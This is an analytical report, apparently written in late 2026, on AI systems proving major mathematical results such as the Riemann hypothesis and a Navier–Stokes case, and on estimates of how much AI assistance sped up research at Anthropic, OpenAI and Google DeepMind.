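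The results relied more on human work than they first appeared to. OpenAI initially said there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it suggests that part of the model's strength was finding and combining what mathematicians had already written.

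### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000 asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Proving A or B would show that a fluid with no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly, while proving C or D would show that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

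In September 2026 OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks, so its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and the force on it remains smooth throughout.

The proof took far more computing power than the August results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. Nearly a hundred agents took about fifty hours to solve one of these, the same breakdown problem for a fluid without viscosity or outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the new solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,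 to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean and checking it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. That is at least ten thousand times the average cost of the August results.

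According to OpenAI, the agents did the mathematics, but people decided which problem looked most promising, when to abandon the others and which ideas to spread. These decisions depend on research taste, and people were still making them even though the model was already strong enough to solve a Millennium problem.

The earlier fluid result also helped directly with the later one. Mathematics can speed up even when the models don't improve, because each new theorem can be used in later proofs. This, rather than better AI, may explain part of the rapid run of results in late 2026.

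The rumours came from the work of two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, on closely related questions. OpenAI acknowledged that they had been first to solve the version of the problem with an external force and no viscosity. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem itself, Understanding AI reported.

### The October release

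OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an even larger set of results on 6 October, from an internal model that was apparently the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the repository held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot.

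OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, so people's main contribution was choosing the problems. The best-known result, on the Riemann zeta function, was one of the exceptions. The Riemann hypothesis states that the function's nontrivial zeros, the inputs where it equals zero and whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, all have a real part of 1/2. The October proof established a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by showing that no zeros have a real part greater than 7/8.

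In practice, the difference affects how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below x. Apart from slowly growing factors, excluding zeros beyond 7/8 limits the error to about x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis limits it to about x^(1/2). If x is 10^24, these limits are about 10^21 and 10^12, so the limit under the full hypothesis is a billion times smaller. Before October, mathematicians could not exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width.

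The model also found a method for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing power in neural networks, that needs fewer steps for large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ steps. The best known method needed about n^2.37, and the model lowered the exponent to 2.25. For n of 10,000, the new exponent alone would make the calculation about three times as fast as the previous best, but the method has a large fixed overhead. *New Math from OpenAI*, a post on the blog thezvi (2026), reports that nobody had found a case where it was faster in practice. A practical version would make this mathematical result a direct contribution to AI research.

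Qubit's *A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) reported that computer-checked Lean proofs initially covered the main results of only 162 of the 722 manuscripts, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs. Chen and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, found that 22 of the release's 121 problems in theoretical computer science still lacked a complete Lean proof. Their agent, which used DeepSeek models that anyone can download, completed three. The hardest of the three proofs required 108 auxiliary results.

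### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a much wider family of functions. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the generalised version was "vastly more important".

The work took about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline, which begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. He and Claude tried several approaches, and by 20 October they were studying the distribution of primes directly. On 15 November they made the decisive advance by combining several methods, and they reached the generalised hypothesis the next day.

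Alpöge chose the approach, which built on a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

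A polynomial's repeated zeros are easy to detect because its derivative is also zero there. For example, (x − 1)² is zero at x = 1, and so is its derivative, 2(x − 1). Whole numbers have no derivative, so there was no obvious way to use Stepanov's method on ordinary primes.

Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he guided the search towards a similar situation in number theory. This led to theta lifts, which carry functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. A long chain of lifts could take the place of a repeated zero. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude had made tens of contributions like it. In his letter, quoted by thezvi, he said that Claude "far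 outpaced me near the finish line".

He also admitted he did not yet understand everything Claude had done. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported a footnote in which he warned that his description of Claude's parts, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Alpöge decided not to publish Claude's full explanation in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released only the Lean proof, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

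Mathematicians could therefore confirm that the proof was correct before anyone understood it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof within a day. They ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proven to never accept an incorrect argument. They also worked from an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

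Another check compiled every file and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem was the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, the main Lean library, so a mistranslation was unlikely. One checker accepted the whole proof in about three minutes and another in 28. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

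It is harder to say how much Alpöge contributed to the success. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed, although it improved a related bound. The successful attempt had a mathematician's guidance, six weeks of work and possibly a newer model, and it came after OpenAI published the quasi-Riemann proof in October. Any of these could explain why it worked. Keating's first impression was that the new proof used completely different ingredients from OpenAI's, so OpenAI's proof may have helped mostly by showing that the problem was within reach.

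Many mathematicians had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require a new theory. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell whether this proof contained new theory or combined existing techniques on an enormous scale. The answer matters for comparisons with AI research, where models in experiments so far had mostly combined known methods.

### The results of 2 December

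Two more results followed on 2 December, from different companies. Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem. When a ball turns around an axis, every point on the axis stays where it is, so the rotation maps the axis to itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, reports that an internal model found a counterexample and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. Proof checkers also accepted a formal version. The paper presenting the counterexample, which Claude signed, is five pages long, so a difficult AI proof doesn't have to be as unwieldy as the Riemann one.

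Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often different class groups occur. A class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorisation. Whole numbers have unique factorisation, so the only way to write 12 as a product of primes is 2 × 2 × 3. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) credits a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

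### Why general-purpose models did best

None of the major results from May 2026 onwards came from a specialised prover like AlphaProof. One likely reason is that specialised provers cover fewer areas of mathematics than language models do. The unit distance proof applied algebraic number theory to plane geometry, and the Riemann proof drew on several distant fields. Language models are trained on text about all of these fields, while a system that works only in Lean is limited at first to what people have defined there.

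A general-purpose model may still be trained heavily on mathematics. Google, for example, used extra theorem-proving data, and reasoning models in general practise on large numbers of mathematical problems. Developers can also build an elaborate system around a general model, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes. But the agents in that system ran code, searched a stored copy of the internet and sent each other messages, an arrangement that could also work on a large software project.

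A model doesn't have to be unusually good at mathematics to help prove a new result. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that Anthropic's models did worse on mathematics benchmarks than their overall ability would suggest, and better on software engineering. Six months later, one of Anthropic's Claude models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, though the gap may have been narrowing by then.

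Hilton expected superhuman mathematical skill to transfer poorly to other work, but so far the models that have done best against human mathematicians have also been good programmers. The separation he described could still occur within a general-purpose model if its mathematical skill grew much faster than its other skills. But a laboratory that trains such a model also gets a coding assistant.

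### Measured against Hilton's standard

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton set the standard that an AI should give a formal answer within a couple of hours to any problem that would take a human mathematician up to about ten years to solve.

On difficulty alone, AI has passed this standard for some problems. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, far more than ten years of work by one person. For the leading results, AI also produced the formal proofs that Hilton required.

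The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours, or 105 with the Lean version, and the Riemann proof took six weeks, so both exceeded the time limit. This is only weak evidence that the systems fall short of the standard, because the problems were probably harder than it requires. The October results averaged about three hours of computing, which is closer to the limit, but most of them had no formal proof when OpenAI released them.

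Reliability is the largest gap. OpenAI's model produced 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, or about one for every eleven, so a user who brought one of those problems would most likely have received no answer. If the failed attempts used as much computing power as the successful ones, each family took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking when the failures are included, rather than three.

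Even this does not prove that the model falls short, because some of the 4,000 problems may be too hard for any human to solve in ten years, and nobody knows which. Alessandro Maria Masullo has an unfinished draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long and written without AI, so perhaps even that problem was within human reach. This uncertainty makes open problems a poor test of whether a model meets Hilton's standard. Problems that people have solved but not yet published would be better, since a failure on one of them would clearly count against the model. The First Proof questions met this condition, but much stronger models have appeared since DeepMind's Aletheia attempted them.

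Fixing the list of problems in advance would also help. Epoch AI did this in September with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget, so a developer can't report only the successes. The laboratories' announcements don't rule out such selective reporting, except for OpenAI's count of 4,000 in October.

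The best-known failures are the remaining Millennium problems, four of which were still open in late November, according to Yam News. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Yang–Mills problem concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The Hodge conjecture is about the shapes that polynomial equations define, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about the rational solutions of certain cubic equations. The October release included proofs of special cases of the last two. OpenAI had tried all the open prize problems in September, but it moved agents away from the others after a few days, so it did not fully attempt them.

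By December 2026, AI could do what Hilton described on some problems, but nobody had shown that it could do so on demand. It was still far from his standard of a system that a mathematician could use like a calculator.

### What the developers disclosed

The developers said much more about how their models worked on the problems than about how they had made the models. OpenAI credited its Olympiad result to general advances in reinforcement learning and to longer thinking, but withheld the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* noted that OpenAI had not answered questions about the model's design, its training data or the cost of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI disclosed that it had been training the model since 28 August and switched to a version with more training during the attempt. Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version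 of Claude he had used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out.

An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton recommended that companies name the model and publish the prompts and computing costs. OpenAI followed part of this advice in October, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the claim of a single prompt and a single agent as unverified until others could repeat the work with the same model. He was questioning how much help the model had received, which a Lean proof can't show.

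Following all the advisory group's recommendations would still not show whether developing the model required AI-assisted research. Prompts and computing costs describe how people used the finished model, not whether AI wrote its training program, generated its practice problems or found the improvement in reinforcement learning that made it so strong. The label "general-purpose" doesn't help either, because people can design both general-purpose and specialised models with or without AI.

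A complete record of the training would show what AI contributed, but not how long people would have taken without it. Suppose OpenAI revealed that AI had written 80% of the code for the model it began training on 28 August. That figure would be the same whether the code was routine or contained a training method that nobody at the company would have thought of. If the code was routine, and a larger team could have written it in an extra month, then without AI the Navier–Stokes proof might have arrived in October instead of September. If it contained such a method, the proof might have taken years longer.

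## How much AI help sped up the laboratories, and how late the mathematics would otherwise have come

How much later the theorems would have come without AI help depends on how much model progress at the laboratories has sped up and how much of that speedup came from AI. Evidence on both came out in autumn 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies behind the main mathematical results.

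### How much faster the models improved

The most thorough investigation covered Anthropic, whose model Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. METR, an evaluation organisation, studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, METR could examine material including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, data on training computing power and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people. It accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

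METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that they have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgement covered only well-specified tasks. That limit matters a good deal for predictions about office work or research taste, but much less for mathematics, where a proof checker provides an exact test of success.

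METR's estimate depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos, which was released to selected users in April 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

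The earlier rate might also be a poor baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low (uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's list of limitations in German). If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the same recent growth would give a factor of 1.6. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy methods others have already tested, and so improve faster without help from AI.

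The measured acceleration at OpenAI was much smaller. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The ratio would be far higher if OpenAI's rate were compared with the years before the first reasoning models, which had already made the index rise much faster by late 2024.

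*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its newest model, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company. Google's internal index, which uses a different scale, had been rising by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. The newer rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Google's progress may have accelerated despite this result. If Google used the usual 5% threshold, a difference of 0.027 points a month is statistically insignificant only if the margin of error is at least that large. The true difference could then be zero, but it could also be 0.054 points a month, which would make progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR's interval for Anthropic starts at 1.5 times, so the two ranges overlap. The two companies may well have accelerated by different amounts, but these measurements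 are too imprecise to show it.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributed most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, and Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. This is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that extra help the rate would be 1.18, so the help would produce about 38% of current progress.

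METR reached its conclusion partly by ruling out the most obvious alternative. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, so they could explain the acceleration only if they had begun to grow faster.

Other causes are harder to exclude. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that methods, data and the organisation of research can change at the same time as the use of AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's share could be well below 80%, although their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training, because a company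 can spend more on staff, data and experiments while its training runs grow at the usual pace.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

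Staff estimates of their own productivity are a poor guide to how much AI has sped up a laboratory. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

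The amount of code people write is easier to measure. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa works out what that could mean for a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree with his views. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each line is as useful as before, a standard economic formula multiplies the researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that every standard formula gave a factor above 2.

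Experiments need chips as well as labour, so if researchers get 2.8 times as much done, models will improve less than 2.8 times as fast. Under the formula given earlier for combining labour and computing power, if ρ is −0.2 and there are no extra chips, 2.8 times as much labour increases research effort by a factor of only 1.6. If software then improves 1.6 times as fast, while hardware provides the other half of progress at its old pace, the overall speed-up factor is 1.3. This is at the bottom of METR's range, but Kwa's figure describes the spring, and Anthropic had considerably better models by October.

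### What the agents did at OpenAI

OpenAI has been more open about how its researchers use AI. In September it announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was then logging 3.1 hours of work by AI agents for every hour of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher than ever before. But agent use and the supply of chips had grown over the same period, so the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

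A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Doubling the agents' success rate can more than double the time they save. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher still has to do about 23 of the original 30 hours of work, plus five hours of checking, and so saves less than two hours. At 46%, the total falls to about 21 hours, and the work goes 1.4 times as fast. Agents may therefore have sped up research only a little in early 2026 but a good deal by the autumn, even though their success rate rose steadily.

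Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks agents can do and mostly delegate those.

The results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 72% at answering technical questions and 35% at launching training runs. In a broader breakdown, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

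Two of the lowest success rates bear on mathematics. Agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. Reinforcement learning needs these environments for practice, so people were still doing much of the work of expanding the training loop. The success rate was even lower, at 25%, for code that runs finished models, although much of this code should be fairly easy to check. The rate is probably low because code in a working system also has to fit with many other programs and remain reliable under heavy use, which a simple test won't show.

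Naam calculates from the same kind of data that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability indexes are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap suggests that an index of well-specified tasks greatly overstates how well AI can do the messier work of a laboratory. METR's speed-up factor could still be right, because METR measured how fast the finished models improved, and an agent can speed that up even if it needs frequent supervision.

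OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By the same formula, losing 40% of the people reduces research effort by 23%, and losing 30% of the computing power reduces it by 17%. To make up for either loss, the agents would have to raise effort by about 20% to 30%. If hardware kept growing as before, models would then improve 10% to 15% faster. This is close to the 17% difference between OpenAI's index and Epoch AI's, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

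People still had most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's ten August results, credited every central idea they named to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the central ideas behind both models.

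These accounts help answer whether AI wrote routine code or contributed methods that people would have missed, which the disclosures about mathematics left open. At least for GPT-6 Astra, AI seems mostly to have helped carry out human ideas. Without that help, OpenAI would probably have built a similar model later. However, researchers may underestimate how much a tool helped them, and OpenAI asked them about the ideas they considered central, not about the many small choices that also affect a model's quality.

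### The length of the delay

The speed-up factor, s, and AI's share of the acceleration, a, are enough for a rough estimate of the delay. Let T be the time from the start of the acceleration to the mathematical result.

If the old rate of progress is 1, the laboratory makes sT of progress in time T. The acceleration is s − 1, and AI is responsible for a(s − 1) of it, so without AI the rate would be s − a(s − 1). The same progress would then take sT/[s − a(s − 1)]. Subtracting the time it actually took gives

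delay = T × [s/(s − a(s − 1)) − 1]

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 13 months after the date from which METR measured the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made 24.7 months of progress in that time. At 1.18 times the old rate, the same progress would have taken about 21 months, so the proof would have come about eight months later, in July 2027.

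The table gives the delay in months for other values, with T kept at 13.

| AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up of 1.3 | Speed-up of 1.9 | Speed-up of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 100% | 4 | 12 | 26 |

With AI's share at 80%, METR's estimated range for the speed-up gives delays of 3 to 15 months. Even the longest delay would put the proof in February 2028, before 2029 to 2033, when Hilton thought vastly superhuman mathematics could plausibly arrive. On these figures, people would have reached the same point without the extra AI help, so the proof was counterfactually independent of it. The proof still depended causally on that help, because AI did part of the work.

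This is an illustration of what METR's numbers would imply, and it depends on several simplifications.

### A changing share

The formula treats AI's share of the speed-up as constant, but METR thought that it had grown over the year and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI's share rose steadily from 20% in October 2025 to 80% in November 2026, with the speed-up still at 1.9, then without AI Anthropic would have made about 19 months' worth of progress at the old rate by November, almost six months less than it actually made. Making up the difference at 1.18 times the old rate would have taken another five months, compared with the eight-month delay if AI's share were constant.

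A second correction makes the delay longer. The old rate already included some AI help, and the formula removes only the help beyond that. The eight-month estimate therefore fits the reading of Hilton's condition in which AI help stays frozen at its 2025 level. With no AI help at all, progress would be slower than the old rate.

Nobody has measured how much AI contributed to Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025. If it was 10%, a laboratory with no AI help would have progressed at 0.9 times Anthropic's actual pace in that period, and at 1.08 times that same Anthropic pace afterwards. It would have started the last 13 months almost two months behind, fallen further behind during them, and reached the Riemann proof nearly a year late.

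AI help also sped up progress indirectly, through the commercial loop. Without AI help, the models would have been weaker and earned less, so the company would have had less money for chips. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that every other cause of progress would have continued unchanged.

### A general index in place of mathematics

None of the three companies has published a speed-up factor for mathematics alone. METR's index is a reasonable substitute because it measures well-specified tasks. METR warns that the index might rise faster than AI's usefulness in less well-defined work. That would be a serious problem for predictions about office work but a smaller one for predictions about proofs.

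A general index can still miss a large improvement in one skill. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses an internal model that scored only 1.5 points above its predecessor on the AECI, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't bother with general skills the model wouldn't need inside the company. A laboratory could likewise focus a model on mathematics, and if AI had helped it build better practice problems, the delay without AI would be longer than one estimated from the index.

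Some mathematical progress also came from sources that the index doesn't measure. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and a company can run more agents by buying more chips, without AI help in research. Alpöge's choice of method and his six weeks of work with Claude also contributed something that would have been available even with a slower research loop. The more a proof depended on these sources, the less a slower rate of model improvement would have delayed it.

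### One laboratory in place of all

Anthropic's figures suit the Riemann proof better than the other results, because Anthropic built the model that Alpöge used. They may be a poor guide to OpenAI's results. With OpenAI's ratio of 1.17 and AI's share at 80%, the delay over the same 13 months would be less than two months. That estimate is probably too low, because the comparison starts from a period when progress was already fast.

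OpenAI's models also improved in a different way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes the company's measurements of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The measurements show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the curve is right, much of OpenAI's earlier progress came from later stages of training, including the training of reasoning models, and the first stage started to contribute again only recently. A single speed-up factor for the whole industry would hide such differences.

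When several laboratories are competing, slowing one may delay a theorem by less than it delays that laboratory, because another may prove the theorem first. If Anthropic had been eight months slower, OpenAI might have proved the Riemann hypothesis in the meantime, since it had already proved a weaker version in October.

But the laboratories also help one another. Alpöge's timeline begins on the day OpenAI published its weaker result, and methods that work at one company soon reach others. If AI help disappeared everywhere, each laboratory would lose its own speed-up and wait longer for its rivals' discoveries.

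### Thresholds

The formula also assumes that a theorem is proved as soon as the models are good enough, but someone also has to attempt the proof. Rumours about rivals prompted OpenAI's concentrated attempt on the Millennium problems, and a model may have been able to produce a proof for some time before anyone asked for it.

Suppose Anthropic's models became good enough for the Riemann proof after nine months, in July 2026, and it took another four months for someone to choose the right approach. Without AI help, the models would have reached the same level after 14.5 months, in mid-December. If Alpöge had found the approach by then, the proof could have followed within weeks, only one or two months later than it actually did. Claude's failed attempt in August is some evidence that the models were not good enough by July, but Claude was working without Alpöge's guidance, so the failure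 may have been due more to the approach than to the model.

Laboratories also release new models at intervals. If a stronger one comes out every few months, a small loss of efficiency can leave the current model just short of what a proof requires, and mathematicians then have to wait for the next one. The delay for one theorem could therefore be a few months longer or shorter than the formula predicts, but the average over many theorems should be affected less.

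The formula assumes that people can eventually make each improvement without AI, at their usual rate. If progress had depended on an idea that only AI could find, the delay would be much longer. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra supports the assumption. The public evidence for Anthropic is thinner, but METR heard that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions fully autonomously. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thought AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. As long as that remains true, a delay of months is more plausible than one of many years.

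### DeepMind's theorems

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research from AI in October, and on 2 December it announced its proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. This seems at first to be more direct evidence that a company can produce new mathematics at this level without AI measurably speeding up its AI research.

However, Google's report also found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation. So AI help probably played some part in DeepMind's mathematics, even if it made little difference to the overall pace.

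A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if AI help grew quickly during the autumn, or if it sped up some parts of the work without yet clearly changing the index. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers, because it measured a rate of progress. But the proof came in December, from an internal version of Gemini 4, and the October figures may not describe how Google developed that version.

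DeepMind may also have benefited from acceleration at other laboratories. It competes with companies whose results show what is possible and whose methods it can sometimes copy. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi called the model a substantial advance for Google but saw no reason to prefer it to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory close behind two others could make steady progress with little AI help of its own while still depending on the help the leaders receive.

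Comparing the companies gives weak evidence both for and against the idea that the research loop mattered a great deal for mathematics. In its favor, OpenAI and Anthropic produced the most famous proofs, and Anthropic has the largest measured acceleration. But OpenAI released far more results than Anthropic, even though its measured acceleration was small. The evidence is weak because there are only three companies, their acceleration was measured with three different indexes, and they spent very different amounts of effort on mathematics.

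DeepMind's older work is clearer evidence that AI can advance in mathematics without automating AI research. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, more than a year before the acceleration that METR measured, using a training method that people had designed. Human researchers with a proof checker and enough chips could therefore take AI from school arithmetic to Olympiad problems in a few years. Progress from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis came almost entirely while AI help was growing, so there is no comparable period without that help.

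## Why forecasts of mathematical milestones came out too late

Nearly everyone who forecast when AI would reach a mathematical milestone chose a date that was too late. One possible reason is that AI sped up progress by helping with AI research, while forecasters assumed the old rate would continue. But forecasters may also have underestimated how much models improve by training on checkable answers, or misjudged how hard the problems were for AI.

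### The prize problems

In November 2025, the median forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was December 2059. The date had moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and to 2035 a week before Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof came out that November. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* adds that Terence Tao, whom many consider the finest living mathematician, had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

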